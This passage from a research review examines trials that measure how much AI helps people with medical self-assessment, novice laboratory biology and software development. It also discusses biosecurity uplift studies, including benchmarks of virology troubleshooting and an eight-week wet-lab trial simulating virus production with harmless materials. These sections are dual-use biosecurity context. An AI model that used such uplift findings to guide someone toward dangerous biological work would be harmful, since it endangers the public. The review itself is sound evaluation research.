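These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also behaved far more uniformly than real people, who disagreed with one another when given the same scenario and model. For the choice of care, the ten simulated answers were either all correct or all wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

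The researchers fitted a line to see whether people did better on the scenarios where simulated patients did better. For the choice of care, the slopes ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, so a simulated score 10 points higher went with a human score only 2 or 3 points higher. A shallow slope is partly expected when nearly all the simulated scores are 0% or 100%, and it doesn't rule out some ability to rank scenarios. For naming conditions, the slopes were all zero or slightly negative, with wide intervals, so the simulation gave no useful indication of where people would struggle.

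Work outside medicine suggests one reason for the higher scores. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares recent simulators with real conversations. Real people reveal about 56% of what they want in their first message, while models prompted to act as users reveal much more. Real people also use about 40% fewer words per piece of information than any simulator in the comparison. A simulated patient that reports most of its symptoms in its first message is easier for a medical model to help than many real patients would be.

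A Chinese trial allows another comparison between simulated and real users. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people the same medical chatbot but randomly chose half to receive short video lessons first, on matters such as how to start and end a conversation. Evaluators scored the conversations for how well participants understood their own health needs, and the average was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a gain of 0.61. An earlier experiment with virtual patients had correctly predicted that the lessons would help, but its gain was about twice as large, at 1.25, though the team was still refining the chatbot at the time. Since everyone in the trial had the chatbot, the 0.61 is the effect of training its users, not of giving people AI.

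*SIM-UT* (2026) nevertheless recommends simulated users as standard practice for testing triage chatbots. Its developers ran more than 5,000 turns of conversation in several languages, based on the circumstances of real patient groups. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, but backed down when the simulated patient played down the symptoms without giving any new medical information. Simulation is well suited to finding dangerous faults like this, because the simulated patient doesn't have to be perfectly realistic to expose them. A study with people is needed to find out how often they happen to real users, and whether those users would be better off with a search engine.

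### What might differ with newer models and real patients

The three models in the UK trial date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users will benefit. More medical knowledge could add little on these ten scenarios because the models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. To help users more, a newer model would have to ask better questions or make its best suggestion easier to recognise. *CARE-Bench* shows how a model can still fail at this. When a user writes only "I feel dizzy", the right response is one targeted question, but the example reply puts that question at the end of a long answer, where a dizzy person could easily miss it.

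StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026), a statistician's commentary, points out that the participants were pretending to be patients. They had a page of text and were paid £2.25. A real patient can check where the pain is and has a strong reason to keep asking, but may also be frightened or confused. The scenarios mostly involved common conditions, which may have helped the control group. The role-play probably isn't the only reason participants' messages were incomplete, because *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, also found that users sometimes leave out important context.

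### Trials with medical students and doctors

AI has produced large gains in some medical trials. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students used a language model. The students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group, an uplift of 45 percentage points. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were right and nobody in the control group was.

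The students differed from the UK participants in ways that probably helped. They knew which findings a doctor would consider important and could judge whether a suggestion fitted the case. Nearly all had used language models before. The diseases were also hard for someone at their stage of training, so the model could supply knowledge that the control group lacked. The trial is small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

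Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 paired decisions about questions on skin conditions. The invitation didn't warn them that some of the model's answers would be wrong. The model improved accuracy overall but also led doctors to rely on it when they shouldn't have, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

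### Trials with real patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice during ordinary appointments at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. Officers didn't need to write a question, which was one of the things members of the public had found difficult in the UK.

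The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests a benefit from the tool but is also consistent with no benefit. The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

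Reviewers rated the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so better notes don't necessarily mean that officers treated patients differently. A separate review of 1,000 red alerts found that 91.8% of the advice was definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the reviewers considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 71.6%. Officers in these clinics also left good advice unused, even though the tool had their notes and they had medical training.

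*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 2,069 patients at two hospitals in China, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The chatbot asked about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes and then wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, a 28.7% reduction. Doctors spent about 0.18 minutes longer reading the reports, so the net saving was roughly 1.1 minutes per patient. Patients who used the chatbot also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, rating this 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who didn't.

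This chatbot took the history itself and passed its suggestions to a specialist, so patients didn't have to know which symptoms mattered or choose among possible diagnoses. The control was also weak, because its reports gave the doctor only the patient's age and sex. The trial didn't measure whether patients could diagnose themselves more accurately, and a shorter consultation isn't necessarily a better one. Its results don't contradict the UK study, because they concern a different use of a language model, in which a doctor still makes the diagnosis.

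## Biology: from question sets to the laboratory bench

Participants in the UK medical trial only had to give an answer, but laboratory biology also requires people to act on one, by growing cells or assembling DNA. Two studies published in February 2026 tested how AI affects novices' performance in biology, one with benchmark questions and the other in a laboratory. AI raised scores on the questions more than threefold but had no clear effect on how many people finished the laboratory work. Participants in both studies could use o3 and models from the Gemini 2.5 series, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models.

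### Novices answering benchmark questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The tasks came from eight benchmarks and required only a computer. Participants in the control condition could search the internet but could not use language models. Those in the AI condition could also use several models as they liked and check one against another.

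The study had two cohorts. Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between the two conditions with each task, in a fixed order rather than at random. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each to one condition for a long coding task, and most did only one task.

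Results on six of the eight benchmarks therefore come from the same ten people, however many questions they answered. Some participants also had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at using AI than most biology novices. The alternating design could have made AI look less useful than it was if people applied what they had learned from a model to the next task.

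AI users did better than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of expert-written troubleshooting questions, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the control group. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. The largest gap was on a coding task about DNA fragments, where AI users averaged 77.8% and the control group 16.7%.

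The exception was a long virology design task, on which the control group scored 58.2% and AI users 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone doing this task received the most important paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hard part, finding the right source. If so, much of the benefit of AI on the other benchmarks may have come from locating and summarising information. The task is weak evidence for that idea, because about 15 people did it and something was accidentally left out of the instructions.

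### Why 4.16 is not a multiplier

Across all the benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. Their abstract describes this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Using the rounded rates:

Risk ratio = 17% / 5% = 3.4

Odds ratio = (17/83) / (5/95) = 3.9

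The gap between 3.9 and the published 4.16 probably comes from rounding the two rates. The figure for how many times as often novices answered correctly with AI is 3.4. AI users answered 12 more questions per 100 correctly but still got about 83 wrong.

The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier hides how low both rates are. This is a fair criticism of the headline, but a low score on very hard questions does not necessarily mean little competence, since experts averaged only 22.2% on the virology test.

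### Comparing assisted novices with experts and models

Novices with AI beat the expert average on the virology test and on the human pathogen test, where experts averaged 31.0%. They scored lower on a molecular biology test, with 25.3% to the experts' 32.5%. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison shows that a novice with AI and more time can answer some of these questions better than an unaided specialist, but not how the same specialist would do with AI or more time.

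Models often did better without the novices.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (biology research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best model) |

On the virology test, the novices' 27.7% was also well below the 43.8% that o3 had scored alone on the complete set of questions. Copying a model's answer onto a form takes no laboratory skill, so something went wrong in how people questioned the models, compared their answers or chose between them. In their written notes, 83.1% of the AI users described trying to verify what a model had told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Verification can lower a novice's score if it leads them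 to reject a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

The researchers interpret the result on Humanity's Last Exam as a sign that people and models work well together on open-ended questions. This is a lot to conclude from 18 questions. The participants' score of 27.8% is equivalent to five right answers, and the best model's 21.1% to about four. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this benchmark early because some participants had found the full questions online. Participants may have beaten the models partly because of what they found on the web.

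### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could complete laboratory work. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models, then attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

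The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without a teacher. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

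The main outcome was completing cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no evidence that AI helped people complete the whole sequence, but there were too few successes to rule out that AI more than doubled their chances.

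Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27.0% of novices would succeed with AI and 12.0% without it. Both predictions were too high, and the expected advantage for the AI group did not appear.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains why luck could so easily affect the main outcome. To succeed, a person had to complete three tasks. If success on one task doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing all three is the product of the individual chances. With individual completion rates of 60%, 30% and 35%, only 6.3% of people would complete all three. If AI raised each rate by a fifth, to 72%, 36% and 42%, 10.9% would. In groups of 76, that is a difference between about five people and about eight, which chance could easily hide.

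### Progress short of completion

Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The one-sided p-value was 0.059, just above the 5% threshold, and an approximate 95% interval for the difference was −2 to +29 percentage points. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

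Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after pipetting into smaller steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of molecular cloning. The 21 leads are not independent, though, because someone who never starts a task completes none of its steps. An early lead can therefore last through the rest of the task without any further help from AI.

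A better analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached. By that measure, the estimated probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI probably helped more people get started and get further, although a half-finished procedure produces nothing usable.

The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of people would succeed with the internet alone, about 43% would succeed with AI, with an interval from 22% to 79%. Hong and colleagues call the likely benefit modest, which fairly describes the central estimate, but a rise from 30% to 79% would be very large.

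The pooled estimate also depends on an assumption, chosen after the trial, that AI's effects on different tasks are related. Good results on one task therefore raise the estimates for the others, which is why the estimated ratio for the core sequence is 1.32 when the observed ratio was 0.79. Sharing information across tasks is sensible when only nine people finished. But if AI is good at explaining cell culture and bad at planning molecular cloning, an average effect describes neither task well.

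### Smaller trials with novices

Earlier hands-on studies can't settle the question. Hong and colleagues describe them as rare, and as very small, short or both. One is a 2025 pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*. Participants attempted a three-day procedure with bacteria, using either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT. The researchers scored whether participants passed checkpoints and observed how they used the tools. Such a pilot is useful for learning where novices get stuck and for designing a larger trial.

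A small pilot gives little information about the size of an effect. Suppose four out of five people succeed with AI and one out of five without it, an observed uplift of 60 percentage points. If AI made no difference and five of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 10% of the time.

Most other published studies have tested planning or finding information. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift when novices worked on bioweapons acquisition with its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. Acting on such results can be reasonable when the possible harm is severe, but these studies don't measure whether anyone could carry out a plan.

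### Missing hands-on skill

One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that novices lacked skills a chatbot can't teach. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people acquire laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, including the muscle memory and trained senses that delicate procedures require. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that producing a working virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. The article adds that someone also has to work out why an experiment failed and how to fix the next one, which textbooks alone can't teach.

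Some of the trial's evidence fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single model. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, both of which are hard to convey in text.

The hands-on barrier was lower than expected for at least one important technique, cell culture. Biologists have traditionally learned it from a mentor because it involves keeping samples sterile and judging the health of cells by eye. Yet 55.3% of the participants with only the internet succeeded within eight weeks without a teacher. However, the trial spared participants the work of setting up a laboratory and acquiring materials, where other practical knowledge might matter.

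*AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a summary of an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, presents the opposite view. It concludes that AI has already surpassed top virologists at the tacit knowledge needed to troubleshoot experiments, because the best models scored about 45% on the Virology Capabilities Test and teams of virologists scored about 40%.

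Moulange and Olvera are partly talking about different things, since Moulange's evidence here comes from a written test and Olvera is mainly concerned with what people learn by hand and through their senses. Hong and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt the stronger claim that high test scores mean the barrier has gone. Its participants had access to o3, which had outscored 94% of the experts on the virology test, but they completed the core sequence no more often than people without AI.

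### Getting useful answers from the models

Another possibility is that the models could have provided enough help, but the novices didn't know how to get it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that most people still ask language models the kind of question they would once have typed into Google. In the laboratory, the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some participants hardly used the models. 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often have been the easiest way to show a model what had gone wrong.

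Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, but its interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a large benefit is still possible. The comparison is also hard to interpret because nobody assigned people to use the models more or less. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, so heavy use may reflect difficulty with the task even if the models' advice is useful.

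The benchmark study is stronger evidence that elicitation matters, since its participants often scored lower than models working alone and the tasks required no physical skill. But those models received complete questions, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. Four hours of general training may not be enough to prepare a novice to do this. METR's account of the laboratory trial, by someone who helped set it up, lists teaching novices to elicit new models as a challenge for future trials.

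A trial could test this explanation directly by giving randomly chosen AI users more training. If they completed more tasks than the other AI users, poor elicitation would have to be part of the reason for the low uplift. In the Chinese trial of a medical chatbot, short video lessons improved people's conversations with the model, although those were easier to improve than success in a laboratory.

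### Wrong advice from the models

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This was clearest in molecular cloning, where participants had to choose DNA fragments and a method of assembling them before doing any work by hand. The models frequently recommended the wrong sequences or materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

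Researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND later used participants' notebooks and conversations to trace where the AI group had failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 of the 77 people requested materials for cloning. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task. The apparent success rate at the bench was therefore 12/56, or 21%, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

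Many of the 56, however, had requested several fragments, including the right ones, so their requests did not show that they could identify which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked which fragments and method each person used in their last attempt.

| How the task ended | People in the AI group |
| --- | --- |
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 |
| Used the right fragments but the wrong method | 4 |
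| Had a workable plan but did not complete the task | 17 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people had a workable plan, so their success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). More people in the AI group failed because they chose the wrong fragments or method than because they couldn't carry out a workable plan. This is good evidence that poor hands-on skill was not the only cause of failure.

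This is not strong evidence that hands-on skill was unimportant, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those 29 may also have been more careful or more capable in general than the other 31 who requested materials, so the 31 might have had a success rate below 41% even with corrected plans. But some of the 29 may have found the right plan too late to finish, in which case 41% understates what they could have done with more time.

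The notebooks show what participants used but not always why. A participant may have followed bad advice, misunderstood good advice or made the choice without asking a model. Bad advice is a plausible cause in many cases, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave it in the transcripts. Their recoding covers only one task, so it can't show how often wrong advice caused failures in other tasks, such as virus production.

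The effects of poor prompts and wrong advice are also hard to separate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than later models do. Novices were less likely than experts to supply a missing detail that might have got the right answer from the same model, or to recognise a wrong answer and ask again. In the benchmark study, people with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. People who followed the models' suggestions more closely tended to score higher on those questions, but during cloning, doing so could mean spending days on a plan that couldn't work.

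### From better advice to better results

Models have improved since the summer of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants during cloning, and they suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. Test scores have also risen. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release OpenAI model, higher than any expert who took the test. The stated uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points probably covers only variation between repeated runs, not variation from the choice of questions.

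As a rough estimate, better advice could have doubled the AI group's success rate on the cloning task. If a newer model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, raising the success rate from 16% to 32%. This assumes that everyone follows the advice and that those who originally chose wrongly are as capable at the bench as those who chose correctly.

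The first assumption is doubtful because many participants in the UK medical trial left a model's correct suggestion out of their answers. A better model might be more persuasive or ask for missing details, but only a study with people can show whether it does. Even if a 2026 model gives better advice than a 2025 model, that doesn't show how many more people would succeed with it than with internet search.

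Tests of planning have the same limitation. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of molecular cloning, uses a simulator to check whether a model's plan would work. The paper states that the benchmark doesn't directly measure whether models improve results at the bench, because a simulator can't reproduce every variation in materials and handling. The benchmark also gives the model a single fixed request, while a scientist would usually come back with questions and unexpected results.

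Automation could make human dexterity less important. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. The researchers showed it the error messages until the instructions ran, which usually took only one correction. All three runs produced the intended DNA, a better result than the model had achieved in simulation. Three runs still leave a lot of uncertainty, and the 95% interval for the success rate starts at 44% by the Wilson method used earlier for perfect scores. The result is evidence of what a model can do with good equipment, but it doesn't show how much a novice gains from the model, because the test had no group working without AI and the researchers already had a robot and knew how to run it.

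No published randomized trial appears to have tested novices in a wet lab with models from 2026. METR says the 2025 trial took four people over a year of dedicated work, so new models can easily come out before researchers finish testing the old ones. The best-supported position is that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help with parts of the work. The size of the benefit from current models is unknown, but the reanalysis and the higher test scores are both reasons to expect it to be larger.

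### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics think a larger trial with novices would still study the wrong people. In *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, Moulange argues that mid-tier actors pose the greater danger. He thinks safety testing has focused on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful.

People with some training could avoid several of the problems that novices had, because they can describe an experiment properly, recognise an implausible suggestion and carry out a sound plan. Like the medical students in the rheumatology trial, trained biologists facing an unfamiliar technique might need a model's suggestions and also know enough to judge them.

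More skilled people don't necessarily gain more uplift from a model. A trained biologist might choose the right DNA fragments without help, so a model that gave perfect advice on that step would add nothing except perhaps speed. Uplift is likely to be largest for people who can almost do a task alone, and the skill level that requires will differ between tasks.

Neither of the February studies shows how much AI helps experts. Zhang and colleagues tested experts only without AI. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign that prior biology experience changed AI's effect on cell culture, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. They mention recent demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster. These show that such help is possible, but not how large the benefit usually is. Some companies have begun to run trials with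 experts. For now, a finding of little uplift among novices should not reassure anyone whose main concern is people who already have laboratory skills.

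## Software: passing tests and helping developers

METR has tested whether AI helps skilled programmers working on code they know well. In early 2025, AI made them slower, although they believed it had made them faster.

### Experienced developers with early-2025 models

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe METR's trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code, and the participants had worked on theirs for five years.

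Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. On the 136 tasks where AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They recorded their own time on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

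Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives an interval of 2% to 39% for this slowdown, so its size is uncertain. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken about 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

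The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time those tasks took, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about how much difference AI made, which is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks people how much faster AI has made them.

The slowdown may have several causes. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to prompt the AI, wait for it and check its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and they reported that it lacked information about their project's unwritten rules. The slowdown was also larger on tasks they were more familiar with. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

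METR's result doesn't apply to all programming. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 96 Google engineers did the same complex task, set by the researchers. AI cut the time by about 21%, although the confidence interval was wide. Those engineers used Google's internal tools from the summer of 2024, several months before METR's study, so older AI can't explain why METR's developers did worse. The choice of tasks and the developers' familiarity with the code are more plausible reasons, since someone who has worked on a project for five years has less to gain from a tool that can explain the code.

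### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

When METR ran its trial, the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without human help. That doesn't necessarily mean they would save a developer time, because the benchmark's automated tests only check whether the code behaves correctly in the cases they cover. The tests don't check whether the code is easy to read, follows the project's style or comes with documentation.

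METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this gap using 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each one, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, four of which had passed, and judged that none could go into its project without more work.

All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't implement the main function correctly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each solution. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch, so the agent had done a good deal of the work.

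Four passing solutions are too few to establish an acceptance rate. Zero acceptances out of four is compatible with a true rate as high as 49% by the Wilson method. The reviewers were also METR's own researchers, who knew that an AI had written the code.

A second review fixed both problems. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

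The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with an average gap of 35 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

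Some of the patches were rejected only because they were badly written, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. The tests had therefore missed faults that would affect users as well as other programmers.

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found that some of the benchmark's tests reject good code, so this assumption could overstate the gap. To check, METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems. They would have accepted a failed patch on only one of those problems, and correcting for this barely changed the result. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% baseline and exaggerate the gap.

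The agents had one attempt at each patch, while a human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer comments. For this reason, METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better prompts or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

A hypothetical example shows why acceptance matters for uplift. A developer who would need 100 minutes to do a job by hand first spends 20 minutes prompting an agent and reading its code. If the code is usable, the job is finished; otherwise, the developer throws it away and starts again.

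Expected time = 20 + (chance that the code is unusable) × 100

If half of the agent's code is usable, the average job takes 70 minutes, 30% less than without the agent. If only a tenth is usable, the average job takes 110 minutes, which is longer than without the agent. The agent could pass the tests on half of the jobs in both cases. In practice, developers often repair flawed code instead of discarding it, which reduces the lost time when the repairs are quick.

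METR says only that its review makes the 2025 slowdown slightly less surprising. That seems right, because the reviews measured whether code was acceptable, not how long people took when working with an agent.

### The follow-up trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and had 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

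Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. The 18% speedup is not directly comparable with the earlier 19% slowdown, because the slowdown was measured across all 16 original participants and the speedup across only the 10 who returned.

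METR considers the data unreliable for several reasons, most of which probably make AI look less helpful than it is.

| Problem | What happened | Likely effect on the estimated speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal to take part | More developers didn't want to do half their work without AI | Too low |
| Withheld tasks | 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI | Too low |
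| Lower pay | Lower pay than in the first trial probably led to more refusals and withheld tasks | Too low |
| Unfinished tasks | Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of them | Too low, if they gave up on the slowest tasks |
| Several agents at once | Developers did other work while an agent was running, so they struggled to record their time | Could be too low or too high |
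| Differences in quality | Some developers produced code of different quality, or with more or fewer tests, when they used AI | Could be too low or too high |

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting jobs that would take them 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and one takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Using AI on all ten would save 18 of 38 hours, or 47%. If the developer keeps the long job out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

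The effect of running several agents is harder to predict. A developer might start an agent on one task, do unrelated work for 40 minutes, then spend 20 minutes checking the agent's code. Recording the full hour would make AI look too slow, because the developer got other work done in that time. Recording only the time spent on the task is fairer, but developers may forget to count short checks, which would make AI look too fast.

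METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit for these developers. The main selection problems do tend to lower the estimates, but the other problems and chance could have raised them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, stating that the new data suggest a "material acceleration" from recent models. That conclusion depends more on the likely direction of the bias and on what developers told METR than on the two measured speedups, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero.

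*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, gives some idea of how much selection might matter. It estimates a speedup of 6% across all the published data, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. If half the relevant work is missing and resembles the cases near the high end, the overall speedup would be about 20%. TFD offers this calculation as a rough exercise, not a best guess, because the published data don't include outcomes for tasks that developers never submitted.

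### METR's newer measurements

One solution to the recruitment problem is to give every participant an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

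Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, and participants couldn't withhold tasks because METR chose the task. Counting active hours also leaves out time when an agent is working alone. But the 1.8 is the uplift from one model over another. It can't be compared with the 18% from the earlier trial, because the pilot had no group without AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, which may suit AI better than most of a researcher's work.

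According to its *Featured Research*, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that increase. The 2025 trial is another reason for doubt, because its participants were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

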